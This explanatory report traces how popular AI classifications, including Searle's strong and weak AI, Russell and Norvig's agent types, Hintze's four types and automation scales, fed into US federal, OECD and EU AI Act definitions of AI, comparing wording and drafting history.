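# How popular classifications of AI shaped its legal definitions

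## The common ways of classifying AI, and what a legal definition does

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term for computer systems that do things people usually think require intelligence, such as playing chess, translating a letter or driving a car. Researchers have never agreed on an exact definition. Instead, they have developed many typologies, or schemes that sort AI systems into kinds or levels. Philosophers, textbook authors and engineers made these schemes for teaching, research or public explanation, not for law.

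Legislatures faced the same problem later. A law on AI has to state what it applies to, and when drafters began writing such laws, people already described AI systems as narrow or general, reactive or learning, and more or less autonomous. Texts and drafting records can show whether the drafters adopted these terms. Judging whether the legal categories pick out the dangerous systems takes evidence from accidents, incidents and tests, because a category's origin doesn't determine how useful it is for safety.

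### Strong and weak, narrow and general

One of the oldest pairs of terms still in use, weak and strong AI, comes from philosophy. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) used weak AI for the view that the computer is a powerful tool for testing theories of the mind, and strong AI for the view that a suitably programmed computer is a mind and literally understands things. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man storms out of a restaurant over a burnt hamburger, such a program could answer that he had not eaten it, although this is not stated in the story.

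Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by shape. He follows the rules and hands symbols back, and people outside cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer has nothing he lacks in the room, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. Critics at Berkeley replied that the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper understands Chinese. He answered that the man could memorise the rest of the system and still understand no Chinese.

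Strong and weak AI in this sense are claims about computers, so they do not divide machines into two groups. The thought experiment also holds the output fixed, so no inspector could settle the matter by testing what a system does.

Usage later shifted towards "narrow" and "general" AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a briefing for members of Congress, used "narrow (or weak)" for AI tailored to particular tasks and "general (or strong)" for intelligent behaviour across a range of them. The same change appears in an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), which has a clause headed "From strong and weak AI to general and narrow AI". The newer terms concern the range of tasks a system can handle, which an outsider can at least observe.

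Accounts of narrow AI are fairly consistent. The White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (National Science and Technology Council, 2016) classifies strategic games, translation, self-driving vehicles and image recognition as narrow AI. It describes narrow AI as a set of separate problems rather than a single technique.

General AI is harder to define. The White House report used the term for a hypothetical system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, and did not expect one for decades. The ISO/IEC definition requires only satisfactory performance on a broad range of tasks, and mentions the stronger sense in a note. A current chatbot that drafts contracts, writes code and explains chemistry easily meets the looser definition, but people still argue about whether it meets the stricter one. Two drafters could therefore both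 write "general AI" and disagree about whether any exists.

### The textbook schemes

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a university textbook first published in 1995, contains two schemes that readers easily confuse. One sorts definitions of AI by whether they concern thought or behaviour, and by their standard of success. That standard is either how closely a system matches people or how well it chooses given the information it has, which Russell and Norvig call rationality. The examples below come from the National Science and Technology Council's summary of the scheme.

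| | Like a human | Rationally |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinking** | Cognitive architectures, neural networks | Logic solvers, inference, optimisation |
| **Acting** | Programs that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text and guesses whether the other party is a person | Software agents and robots that perceive, plan and act to reach goals |

These are research goals more than types of product. A team that wants to model human thought compares its program's reasoning steps with those of people solving the same problem, while a team that wants a program to act rationally looks at its results and may not care whether a person would have reached them the same way.

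The textbook's other scheme sorts agents, meaning anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, by how the program chooses its next action. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, develop it with the example of an automated taxi:

- A simple reflex agent applies a rule to whatever it perceives now. If the car in front is braking, brake.
- An agent that keeps track of the world also stores something about the past. On older cars a single camera image may not show whether the red lights are brake lights, so the taxi has to compare it with the previous frame.
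- A goal-based agent works out where each action would lead. At a junction the right turn depends on the passenger's destination, which no rule about brake lights can supply.
- A utility-based agent scores outcomes on a numerical scale. Many routes reach the destination, and the score lets the taxi trade speed against safety.

When it rains, a goal-based taxi can update its estimate of how well its brakes work, and its driving changes accordingly. For a reflex taxi, somebody has to rewrite many of the rules.

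A designer can add learning to any of these four types, although summaries often place it above them as a further level. For example, a taxi that brakes by simple reflex may have learned the reflex from data. A taxi can also have an elaborate utility function and never change after it leaves the factory.

Russell and Norvig also used "autonomous" in an unusual sense, calling a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. Suppose a clockmaker knows that a customer will fly to Australia on a certain date and builds in a six-hour adjustment. The clock will show the right time, but the intelligence belongs to the clockmaker. Russell and Norvig noted in a footnote that the familiar meaning is closer to "not under the immediate control of a human". Regulators now tend to use "autonomy" for acting without human involvement and "adaptiveness" for changing behaviour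 by learning after deployment.

ISO/IEC use a third meaning, calling a system autonomous only if it can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside control. They call a system automated if it merely runs without human intervention under specified conditions. By that standard, an ordinary driverless taxi is automated but not autonomous, because it cannot switch itself from carrying passengers to delivering goods.

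### Hintze's four types

Many non-specialists meet a much more recent scheme in online explainers. *The four types of AI* (Hintze, 2016) divides AI into reactive machines, limited memory, theory of mind and self-awareness. Arend Hintze, then an assistant professor at Michigan State University, opens the essay by complaining that the previous month's White House report dwelt on mainstream machine learning and dismissed Hintze's own field, the evolution of AI systems, in half a sentence. The World Economic Forum republished the essay, which also ran on Robohub as *Understanding the four types of AI, from reactive robots to self-aware beings* (2016).

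Hintze's example of a reactive machine is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Apart from a rule about repeated moves, it ignores everything before the present position. Self-driving cars are his example of limited memory, because they track the speed and direction of other cars over time. Machines with theory of mind would represent the thoughts and feelings of others, and self-aware machines would represent themselves. Hintze presented both as work for the future.

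Retellings have changed the meaning of the second type, limited memory. In the Robohub text, the car's observations are transient, and it does not store them as experience to learn from. Coursera, the online course company, describes limited-memory machines as "learning from data", which is nearly the opposite. In another passage, Coursera credits the four types to Hintze and places most machine learning models among the reactive machines. Any rule for "limited memory AI" would therefore have to specify which version it covers.

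### Scales of automation

Engineers who study human operators asked instead how a person and a machine divide the work. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms, emphasizing how the operator's control varies with the degree of automation. Divers were reaching their depth limits and nobody could yet build a fully autonomous robot for the job, so engineers had to decide how much of the work to give to a computer.

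An operator could share control with the computer, both working on the same task at once, or trade it, giving the computer a whole task and taking control back afterwards. One experimental system of the period could take a nut off a bolt. The operator positioned the arm and pressed a button, and the computer unscrewed the nut, put it in a box and returned control. The operator could take over at any moment by pulling the control stick. Later writers mostly cite Sheridan and Verplank for a ten-step scale that runs from a person doing the whole job to a computer doing it and deciding whether to tell the person.

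Such scales were partly a reaction against the traditional practice of assigning each task either to the human or to the machine. Intermediate levels were expected to keep operators involved, so that they would have less trouble taking over than if they had only been watching the machine. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (*Ergonomics*, 1999) studied people handling a changing control task at various levels of automation. The best-known scale today is the six levels of driving automation in the engineering document SAE J3016.

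A level of this kind describes an arrangement between a person and a machine, so the software alone does not determine it. The underwater arm ranks high on the scale when it runs the nut program and low when the operator steers it by hand, even though the computer on board is the same.

### Three jobs for a definition

A definition in a statute can determine whether the law applies, and most AI laws use the term "AI system" for this purpose. The National Science and Technology Council acknowledged that it is hard to separate AI from other software, because people may think a problem needs AI until somebody solves it, and then regard the solution as routine data processing. A definition can easily be both over-inclusive, covering cases the law has no reason to cover, and under-inclusive, missing cases it should cover. Some legislatures instead regulate "automated decision systems", which they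 define by the decisions that software makes or supports, whatever technique it uses.

Legal definitions also sort what they cover, so that different systems or companies have different duties. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) examined the division between AI models and AI systems. A model is the trained component, and a system is the model plus the other parts that make it usable. The EU AI Act gives separate obligations to those who provide models and those who provide or deploy systems, so their obligations depend on how the two are distinguished.

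The difference between an AI model and the system built on it has already mattered in court and regulatory cases. A Chinese court convicted the developers of the app AlienChat of producing obscene material. It did not blame the maker of the underlying model, because components added at the system level had elicited the material. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used in training. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures, but the data may have remained embedded in the model, where changes to the service could not remove it.

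The third job of a legal definition is to set the threshold at which extra duties apply. Drafters usually need a proxy for this, an easily observed property that stands in for one that is hard to observe. A speed limit uses speed as a proxy for recklessness because speed is far easier for police to measure. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest current capability. The usual proxy for them is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

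A typology may suit one of these jobs but not the others. Scales of automation suit sorting duties, because they already describe who is doing the work. They help much less in deciding whether software is AI, since a thermostat also runs without human intervention. Searle's distinction could not do any of the three jobs, because nobody can measure it.

### Evidence of influence and evidence of risk

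A statute can resemble a typology for several reasons, some much easier to prove than others. The best evidence of borrowing is a distinctive run of words from the earlier text that reappears verbatim in the later one, ideally with a drafting record that confirms the source. ISO/IEC, for example, name the older standard from which they took their definition of automation, and note that they changed "a process or equipment" to "a process or system". They include no such note with their definitions of narrow AI, general AI and autonomy.

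A documented common source ranks below that, because two laws may match when both drew on a third text, even if neither influenced the other. AI definitions often share a source. Sun and colleagues collected definitions word for word from more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, traced the citations back, and found that most of the definitions in regulation and standards come from a small number of sources.

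Resemblance alone is the weakest evidence that one classification came from another, as Hintze's types show. His reactive machines look very like the simple reflex agents in Russell and Norvig's textbook, and his limited-memory machines look like their agents that keep track of the world. But in the Robohub text, Hintze cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks on machines that work without an internal picture of the world, and does not mention Russell and Norvig. The two schemes also classify chess programs differently. Hintze puts Deep Blue in the lowest class because it has no memory of the past, whereas Russell and Norvig use game-playing programs as examples of utility-based agents, the most elaborate of their four designs, because such programs make fine distinctions between board positions.

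Even exact copying proves only that the words travelled. A drafter can lift a phrase that makes no difference to anyone's duties.

Risk needs a different comparison: do systems inside a category cause more harm, or more serious harm, than systems outside it? Raw counts will not answer this. Let *H* be the total harm, with each incident weighted by its seriousness, and *E* the amount of use, in miles driven or hours of operation. A category tracks danger if

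*H*(inside) / *E*(inside) > *H*(outside) / *E*(outside).

Suppose one category of AI has 30 incidents in a million hours of use and another has 10 equally serious incidents in 100,000 hours. The second has fewer incidents but more than three times the rate. Records of AI incidents often include the count without the hours of use, which limits what anyone can infer from them.

The risk of an AI system also depends on what it replaces. The National Science and Technology Council advised regulators to weigh the risks that AI removes from a product alongside those it adds, and expected automated vehicles to save many lives by reducing driver error. Automated vehicles could therefore have more accidents than other software and still be safer than the drivers they replace.

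A higher average rate of harm does not show that every system in a category is dangerous, because a few very dangerous systems can raise the average of an otherwise harmless category. Russell and Norvig's list of example agents includes a refinery controller, which opens valves and adjusts temperatures, and an interactive English tutor, which prints exercises and corrections. An engineer could build the controller as a simple reflex agent and give the tutor goals, memory and the ability to learn. The tutor would then be more advanced under nearly every scheme described here, but the controller would still be more dangerous because it could cause an explosion at the refinery.

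## How a textbook classification became United States law

The White House report of October 2016 summarised Russell and Norvig's four approaches to AI: thinking like a human, acting like a human, thinking rationally and acting rationally. In August 2018, much of that summary became part of a federal statute. The wording is easy to trace because the drafters at each stage reused many of the words from the previous text.

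### From a White House report to a Senate bill

The National Science and Technology Council, which wrote the report, gave three ways of dividing up AI in a single paragraph. It listed the textbook's four approaches, then five problem areas from the venture capitalist Frank Chen, including perception and natural language processing, and finally five "tribes" of researchers described by Pedro Domingos, an AI researcher himself. His symbolists reason with abstract symbols, while his connectionists build structures inspired by the human brain. The council endorsed none of these schemes and took their variety as a further reason why it is hard to say exactly what counts as AI.

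On 12 December 2017, three senators and two members of the House introduced a bill that drew such a line anyway. In a press release, *Young Introduces Bill to Promote and Understand the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2017), the sponsors complained that the United States had no federal policy on AI. Their bill, the *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (U.S. Senate, 2017), would have created a committee with 19 voting members to advise the Secretary of Commerce. Its definition of AI mainly set what the committee would study, and the committee could revise that definition.

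The drafters took three of the textbook's four approaches from the council's report, along with the council's examples. For systems that act rationally, the examples were "intelligent software agents and embodied robots" that reach goals "via perception, planning, reasoning, learning, communicating, decision-making, and acting". The bill repeats this wording, with "e.g." changed to "such as", and also includes the council's examples of thinking and acting like a human.

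Two more of the bill's definitions came from the same part of the report. The definition of narrow AI lists the council's four examples in the same order: "playing strategic games, language translation, self-driving vehicles, and image recognition". The definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) describes a "notional future" system, which is also the council's phrase.

The bill cites no source for this material, but direct copying from the council's report is much more likely than a shared source. A shared source would have to contain the textbook summary, the list of narrow applications and the unusual phrase "notional future", all of which appear within two pages of the report. The drafters also knew of the council, since they gave it a non-voting seat on the proposed committee.

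The bill left out the textbook's category of thinking rationally, which probably made little practical difference. For example, an optimisation program that assigns airline crews to flights belongs to that category, but it could still count as AI under another part of the bill, which covers techniques that "seek to approximate some cognitive task".

The council's summary of the textbook has no counterpart to that part, or to the bill's long opening part, which covers systems that handle unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight or that learn from experience. The opening part ends with a sliding scale: the more human-like a system is within its tasks, the more AI it uses. This scale may help a committee think about AI, but it doesn't give officials a threshold for when software counts as AI.

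### The route into the defence act

The FUTURE of AI Act did not become law. In late April 2018, the Congressional Research Service (2018) reported that the government still had no official definition of AI. But Representative Elise Stefanik had already used a shorter, five-clause version of the bill's definition on 20 March in the *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2018), a bill to set up a commission on AI and national security. Senators Joni Ernst and Catherine Cortez Masto used the same five clauses in their own bill for such a commission, the *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (U.S. Senate, 2018).

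Congress enacted those five clauses on 13 August 2018 as section 238(g) of the annual defence authorization act, which sets policy and spending limits for the Department of Defense. On 18 June the Senate had passed its version of the act, the *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (U.S. Senate, 2018). Section 226 of that version required the Secretary of Defense to coordinate the department's AI work and appoint a senior official to lead it, but did not define AI. Section 238 of that version was about soldiers' exposure to blasts in training. The definition was therefore added to the AI provision in the last eight weeks before enactment. The bills do not show who added it.

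*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a handbook on legal definitions from the policy organisation Aspen Digital, prints the enacted text. It dates the first definition of AI in Congress to the defence act, but the FUTURE of AI Act had included a definition eight months earlier.

Two later documents adopted the definition in section 238(g) by citing it: President Trump's *Executive Order 13960* (White House, 2020), on the government's own use of AI, and memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The last column of the table therefore also covers those documents.

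| Element | White House report, October 2016 | FUTURE of AI Act, December 2017 | Section 238(g), August 2018, and documents citing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking like a human | Cognitive architectures, neural networks | Same examples | Merged into "designed to think or act like a human", with the same examples |
| Acting like a human | Passing the Turing test, with the abilities this takes | Same, plus any "comparable test" | Merged with thinking; the Turing test is gone |
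| Thinking rationally | Logic solvers, inference, optimisation | Absent | Absent |
| Acting rationally | Software agents and robots that achieve goals, with a list of seven activities | Same wording | Nearly the same wording; "via" becomes "using" |
| Coping with unpredictable circumstances, or learning | No counterpart in the textbook summary | Opening part of the definition | Separate clause; systems now learn "when exposed to data sets" |
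| Tasks that need human-like abilities | No counterpart in the textbook summary | A remark within the opening part | Separate clause |
| Techniques that approximate a cognitive task | No counterpart in the textbook summary | Included, with machine learning as the example | Nearly the same wording |
| Narrow AI | Four example applications | Defined by the same four | Absent |
| General AI | A "notional future" system that matches people on all cognitive tasks | Defined, with emotional and social behaviour added | Absent |

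The clauses in Stefanik's bill match the statute's except in the spelling of "decision making", so most of the rewriting happened between December 2017 and March 2018, when somebody removed the Turing test and merged thinking with acting. The people who finished the defence act used a text that already existed.

### What the rewording changed

Some seemingly minor edits affect what counts as AI. In the FUTURE of AI Act, the remark about human-like perception, planning and communication described what the systems in the opening part might do. Section 238(g) makes it a separate clause, and a system needs to satisfy only one clause. Suppose a factory program inspects circuit boards by fixed rules while a technician confirms every result. The program does not learn and is closely supervised, so it would fall outside the bill's opening part. But it can qualify under the statute because the inspection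 takes human-like perception.

The new phrase "designed to" makes the definition depend on what a system's makers intended rather than on what the system is. The 2017 bill covered "systems that think like humans". Searle would have objected that running a program is never enough for thinking, and a lawyer could have used that objection to argue that no system fit the category. The new wording avoids this dispute because one can establish what an engineer was trying to build without deciding whether the result thinks.

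The borrowed examples fit the new wording badly. The council gave neural networks as an example of systems that think like humans, and the statute keeps them as an example of systems "designed to think or act like a human". But a small neural network that reads handwritten amounts on cheques was designed only to read numbers. An official has to decide whether the example or the general phrase determines if the definition covers the network.

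The five clauses are also not levels. In an undated commentary, Stanford Law School tried to match them to the levels of a separate AI taxonomy, in what it called a first pass, and placed the first clause at levels B to D and the second at levels C and D. This matching came after the law, so it is not evidence that the drafters had a ranking of AI types in mind, and the overlap between the two clauses suggests that they did not.

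### Why narrow and general AI dropped out

Neither "narrow AI" nor "artificial general intelligence" appears in section 238(g), although both were in the 2017 bill. Members of Congress were using the terms at the time. On 26 June 2018, seven weeks before the defence act became law, two House subcommittees held a hearing, *Artificial Intelligence With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2018). Its stated purpose included understanding the difference between narrow and general intelligence. Representative Barbara Comstock, who chaired it, said that a machine that excels at poker could not parallel park a car, and that artificial general intelligence was decades away.

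That matched the National Science and Technology Council's 2016 forecast, which followed what the council called the consensus of private-sector experts. Individual predictions ranged from 2030 to centuries away. The council also warned that past forecasts had been too optimistic. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty.

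Besides citing the forecast, the council argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not fears of superintelligent machines were justified. It said the government should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems and fund research on longer-term capabilities. It concluded that concerns about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy".

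If that is right, a legal category for AGI is unnecessary, because no rule would depend on it. The argument fails if general AI brings dangers that measures for existing systems do not address. The council itself described a possible example, a scenario in which machines become too capable for people to understand or control. It expected work on present-day risks to build the capacity to handle that scenario too.

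No drafting record links the council's advice to the missing terms. The purpose of the defence act offers a simpler explanation. Section 238 made one official responsible for the department's AI projects. By the council's account, all of those projects were narrow AI in 2018, so dividing AI into narrow and general would have put them all in the same group.

### From the Pentagon to the civilian agencies

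In a chapter of the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, Mark Dalton explains that a broad definition let the Department of Defense coordinate very different projects and justify spending on them. The department set up its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018 and could track AI spending across the defence budget.

Dalton also finds the definition far too broad. The clause on techniques that approximate a cognitive task could cover basic statistical models and ordinary rule-based software, and the text does not specify how much human oversight is "significant". He warns of "AI washing", in which people label conventional software as AI to win money or prestige. In a budget exercise, a loose definition mostly wastes money and muddles the accounts, but the consequences change when the same words decide who has to follow a rule.

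A White House order in December 2020 used a definition of AI that Congress had written for the military, but the order applied to civilian agencies. They had to list their non-classified, non-sensitive uses of AI every year, share the lists with one another and make them public. They also had to check existing uses against nine principles, including accuracy, safety and transparency, and either bring into line or retire any that fell short. The order excluded the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies.

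The order adopted the definition only "as a reference point" and directed the budget office to add further definitions where necessary, apparently because the definition was inadequate by itself. The order also exempted AI inside common commercial products, such as word processors and map navigation. Section 238(g) has no such exemption, and an agency that applied it literally might have had to list every computer with a spelling checker. The exemption depends on the kind of product, unlike the test Congress borrowed, which depends on how human-like the software is.

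### A second federal definition

On 1 January 2021, twenty-nine days after the order, Congress enacted another definition (15 U.S.C. 9401(3)) in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates AI policy across the government. According to the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2022), artificial intelligence is a machine-based system that can, for "a given set of human-defined ...", make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments.

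This wording comes almost unchanged from the 2019 definition by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an international body that advises governments on economic policy. Congress added three steps in which the system perceives its environment, uses automated analysis to abstract what it perceives into models, and uses those models to formulate options for information or action. The text no longer includes any of the textbook's four approaches, and it does not compare machines with people.

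In the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, Nathan Walker counts six executive orders between 2023 and 2025, some signed by President Biden and others by President Trump, that use the 2020 act's definition of AI. One was Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, Biden's main AI order, which Trump later revoked. Trump's Executive Order 14179 of 23 January 2025 also takes its definition of AI from the U.S. Code's *Definitions*.

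The two federal definitions overlap heavily, but a system can meet one without meeting the other. For example, a benefits office might screen applications with a program that follows rules its staff wrote by hand. The program arguably approximates a cognitive task, which is enough for section 238(g), but it probably falls outside the 2020 definition because it does not build a model from what it perceives. Yet it could wrongly refuse a family's application as easily as a program that had learned its rules from data.

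A system may also meet the definition in section 238(g) but not the 2020 one. Walker points out that some AI agents increasingly set their own goals, which fits poorly with "human-defined objectives". A lawyer could argue that such an agent is outside the 2020 definition, or that it is covered because it still serves a goal that a person set at the start. The dispute hardly matters under section 238(g), because a system that works in unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight qualifies regardless of who chose its goals.

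Federal agencies have to work with both definitions. Ten weeks after Trump's order of January 2025 used the newer one, the budget office used the older one in memorandum M-25-21, its guidance on federal use of AI. The office had good legal reasons to keep the older text, whatever its faults. As Walker notes, Congress itself used section 238(g) in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. A provision from that act in the U.S. Code also directs the office to consider the principles of Executive Order 13960 when it writes guidance on AI. Walker calls the memorandum's citation incorrect because the older definition is outdated, but that criticism is too harsh.

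Recent proposals do not show a steady move to the newer definition either:

- An amendment proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026, which deals with antitrust law, defines AI by section 238(g).
- A bill on autonomous weapons in the U.S. Congress of 2025–2026 points to the 2020 definition.
- Representative Ted Lieu's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would amend the list of definitions that contains the 2020 text.

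The antitrust proposal uses the definition from the defence act, while the weapons bill uses the one that Congress wrote for the whole government. Subject matter does not explain the choice, but habit may explain more of it. In the handbook's introduction, Nicholas Garcia reports that interviews with legislative staff and policy drafters showed that they often reused old definitions with little awareness of the assumptions that came with them. The handbook identifies section 238(g) as the definition that drafters most often adopt by reference without changes.

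Walker would replace the 2020 text with one that mentions both general-purpose AI and "narrow AI applications" for specific sectors, so that oversight matches how a system is used. A general-purpose system might come under rules common to all agencies, while overseeing a diagnostic program would also require medical expertise. The federal definition would then include narrow AI, and the term would help determine oversight, which it did not do in 2017.

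### AGI returns as a subject for study

AGI has already reappeared in another defence bill. In December 2025, DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) described a compromise text that House and Senate negotiators had just released. The text would require the Pentagon to form an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior leaders to examine the military implications of AGI and other advanced AI. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 is now law and has a subtitle on AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

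This is a change from 2016, when the White House advised that such systems should have little effect on current policy. The legal use of the term has changed less. The FUTURE of AI Act would also have created a committee to advise on AGI. Both proposals use the term to specify what officials should study, and neither places duties on a company because its product counts as AGI.

A committee can work with a vague subject, but a regulator who used AGI as a threshold would need a way to tell when a system had crossed it. The 2017 definition would have made that very difficult because it required behaviour at least as advanced as a person's across the range of "cognitive, emotional, and social behaviors". A system could outperform specialists in biology and computer security and still fall short because it judged people's feelings poorly. Its maker would then escape the duties tied to the threshold,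 even though the system's technical abilities were the main reason for concern. Drafters who wanted a workable threshold have mostly used other categories, such as general-purpose and frontier models.

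## How autonomy and adaptiveness entered the OECD and EU definitions

When Congress adapted the OECD definition in 2020, it left out the second sentence, "AI systems are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy." The European Union kept most of those words in the AI Act of 2024 and added a newer phrase about systems that change after deployment. Popular typologies also sort AI by how independently it acts and whether it learns, so if any of them influenced EU law, the evidence is most likely to be in these two phrases.

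### The textbook agent behind the OECD's definition

The European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, mentioned autonomy before the OECD did. In April 2018 it described AI as systems that analyse their surroundings and act intelligently, "with some degree of autonomy", to achieve particular goals. *A definition of AI* (2018), by the Commission's advisory High-Level Expert Group on AI, starts from that description, but the definition it proposes does not mention autonomy. It lists the steps by which a system pursues a goal: perceiving its environment, interpreting the data, reasoning about it and choosing the best action.

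The group credited Russell and Norvig's textbook for the idea that an AI system is above all rational. In the group's example of an automatic floor cleaner, a camera photographs the floor, a reasoning module works out whether it is dirty, and the system switches on a vacuum cleaner if it is. The group called rational systems "a very basic version of AI systems" because they do not adapt their behaviour over time. A "learning rational system" also checks how successful its last action was and adjusts its rules for deciding. The group's definition covers both kinds, since the group wrote only that AI systems "can also be designed to learn". Its final version of 2019, which Sun and colleagues excerpt, covers systems that "can either use symbolic rules or learn a numeric model".

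The OECD had meanwhile convened more than 50 experts of its own, who met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Their work led to the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which member countries adopted that May. Its definition was the sentence about human-defined objectives that Congress later adapted, followed by the sentence on autonomy.

Sun and colleagues give the fullest account of where this text came from. They manually searched official documents from the EU, the United States and China published up to October 2025. They also searched three academic databases for papers published since 2012 in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI system", "AI model" or a synonym. They kept 37 of the 896 papers left after removing duplicates. The two searches produced 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms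 but only 43 of AI models, with some definitions counted twice.

They trace a line from the 2009 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, through a paper by the OECD's experts, *Scoping the OECD AI Principles*, to the Recommendation. The evidence is strong, since the experts named the textbook as their conceptual basis and the OECD confirms that their paper informed the Recommendation.

The OECD experts' paper gives "intelligent agent" as another name for an AI system. Its diagram closely follows the one in Russell and Norvig's textbook. In both, sensors take in the environment, a middle step turns that input into a choice, and actuators carry out the choice. Russell and Norvig call the middle step the agent function, and the OECD's experts called it the "operational logic".

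The OECD's experts borrowed from Russell and Norvig's textbook but departed from it over models. In the textbook, only some agents keep a model of the world, and the simple reflex taxi has none. The experts assumed that every AI system turns what it perceives into a model and uses the model to work out its options. Read strictly, their description excludes the textbook's simplest agent.

The Recommendation dropped this part, but Congress kept it in the US definition of 2020. The definition's three steps closely match the experts' paper, except that the experts allowed the model to be built "manually or automatically", whereas Congress wrote "in an automated manner". The benefits office's hand-written rules could therefore meet the experts' description but probably fall outside the American one.

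The same paper helps to explain why a definition would mention levels of autonomy. The experts listed sensors, operational logic and actuators as the main elements of an AI system. A program that calculates credit scores has no actuator, because bank staff approve or refuse the loan. The experts' diagram accommodates such programs by allowing people to serve as sensors and actuators. Sun and colleagues observe that later documents often call such programs AI with a low level of autonomy. On that reading, mentioning levels of autonomy widens the definition to include software that only advises people.

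The phrase has no proven source. *A.I. go by many names* (2024) cites a later edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, in which AI is expected to act with some autonomy, persist over time and adapt to changes in its environment, so both ideas were available there. The idea of levels also resembles the scales that engineers such as Sheridan and Verplank used for undersea robots. But Sun and colleagues do not trace the OECD's wording to those scales, and the resemblance alone does not prove that the OECD's experts had them in mind.

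### From a list of techniques to Article 3(1)

The Commission left autonomy out of the definition of AI in its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU Proposes New Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021) quoted the definition five days before the formal proposal. The definition covered software that uses at least one technique from a list and produces content, predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The Commission took the phrase about objectives word for word from the OECD's definition and added "content" to the OECD's outputs.

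An annex listed the techniques in three groups: machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and a mixed group of statistical, search and optimisation methods. The Commission wanted the list to give companies legal certainty and planned to update it as technology changed. Lawyers quickly objected to the list's breadth. Clifford Chance's *The new EU regulation on artificial intelligence* (2021) warned that the definition could capture almost any software that businesses use. For example, a spreadsheet that fits a trend line to last year's sales uses a statistical method.

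The objection was a fair reading of the definition, but the definition alone did not determine a company's duties. Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explained that the Commission combined a broad definition with specified categories and uses. The sales spreadsheet would have counted as AI but been subject to almost no requirements. The definition's breadth matters more when the same spreadsheet helps decide who gets a job.

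National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, wanted a narrower definition. The Council's position of December 2022 removed the third group of techniques. It also required a system to operate with "elements of autonomy" and to infer how to achieve its objectives using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches (Wilson Sonsini, *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act*, 2022). According to JD Supra, the Council made these changes to distinguish AI easily from simpler software.

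In June 2023, the European Parliament removed the techniques from the definition and returned to the OECD's "machine-based system" and "varying levels of autonomy". It also replaced human-defined objectives with "explicit or implicit objectives", and real environments with physical ones. Its definition did not use the Council's verb "infers" or mention adaptiveness.

Adaptiveness arrived with the OECD's revision of 8 November 2023. In its explanation of the changes, the OECD gave a reason for each:

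- **Objectives** can be implicit as well as explicit. A self-driving system may obey traffic rules without having any representation of their purpose, which is to protect lives.
- **"Infers, from the input it receives"** underlines the role of input, which can be rules or data and can come from people or machines.
- **"Content"** makes clear that generative AI is included.
- **"Physical"** replaces "real" because virtual environments are real too.
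- **"Adaptiveness after deployment"** reflects the fact that some systems continue to evolve in use, such as voice recognition that adjusts to its user.

The OECD also dropped the words "designed to operate with varying levels" because it feared that people would think they described a single system whose autonomy rises and falls over time. The new sentence compares different systems: "Different AI systems vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment." The Living Library, a website that collects writing on governance, lists Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the textbook from which the definition descends, as an author of this explanation.

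EU legislators adopted most of the OECD's revised text but kept the phrase "designed to operate with", which the OECD had just dropped. Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, an AI system is one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment".

| Text | Autonomy | Adapting in use | What separates AI from other software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2018 | "Some degree" | Not mentioned | Intelligent behaviour |
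| EU expert group, December 2018 | Not mentioned | Optional | Perceiving, reasoning and choosing the best action |
| OECD, May 2019 | "Varying levels" | Not mentioned | Predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives |
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Three groups of techniques |
| Council, December 2022 | "Elements of autonomy" | Not mentioned | Inference, using two groups of techniques |
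| Parliament, June 2023 | "Varying levels" | Not mentioned | Outputs for explicit or implicit objectives |
| OECD, November 2023 | Systems "vary in their levels" | Systems vary in this too | Inference from input |
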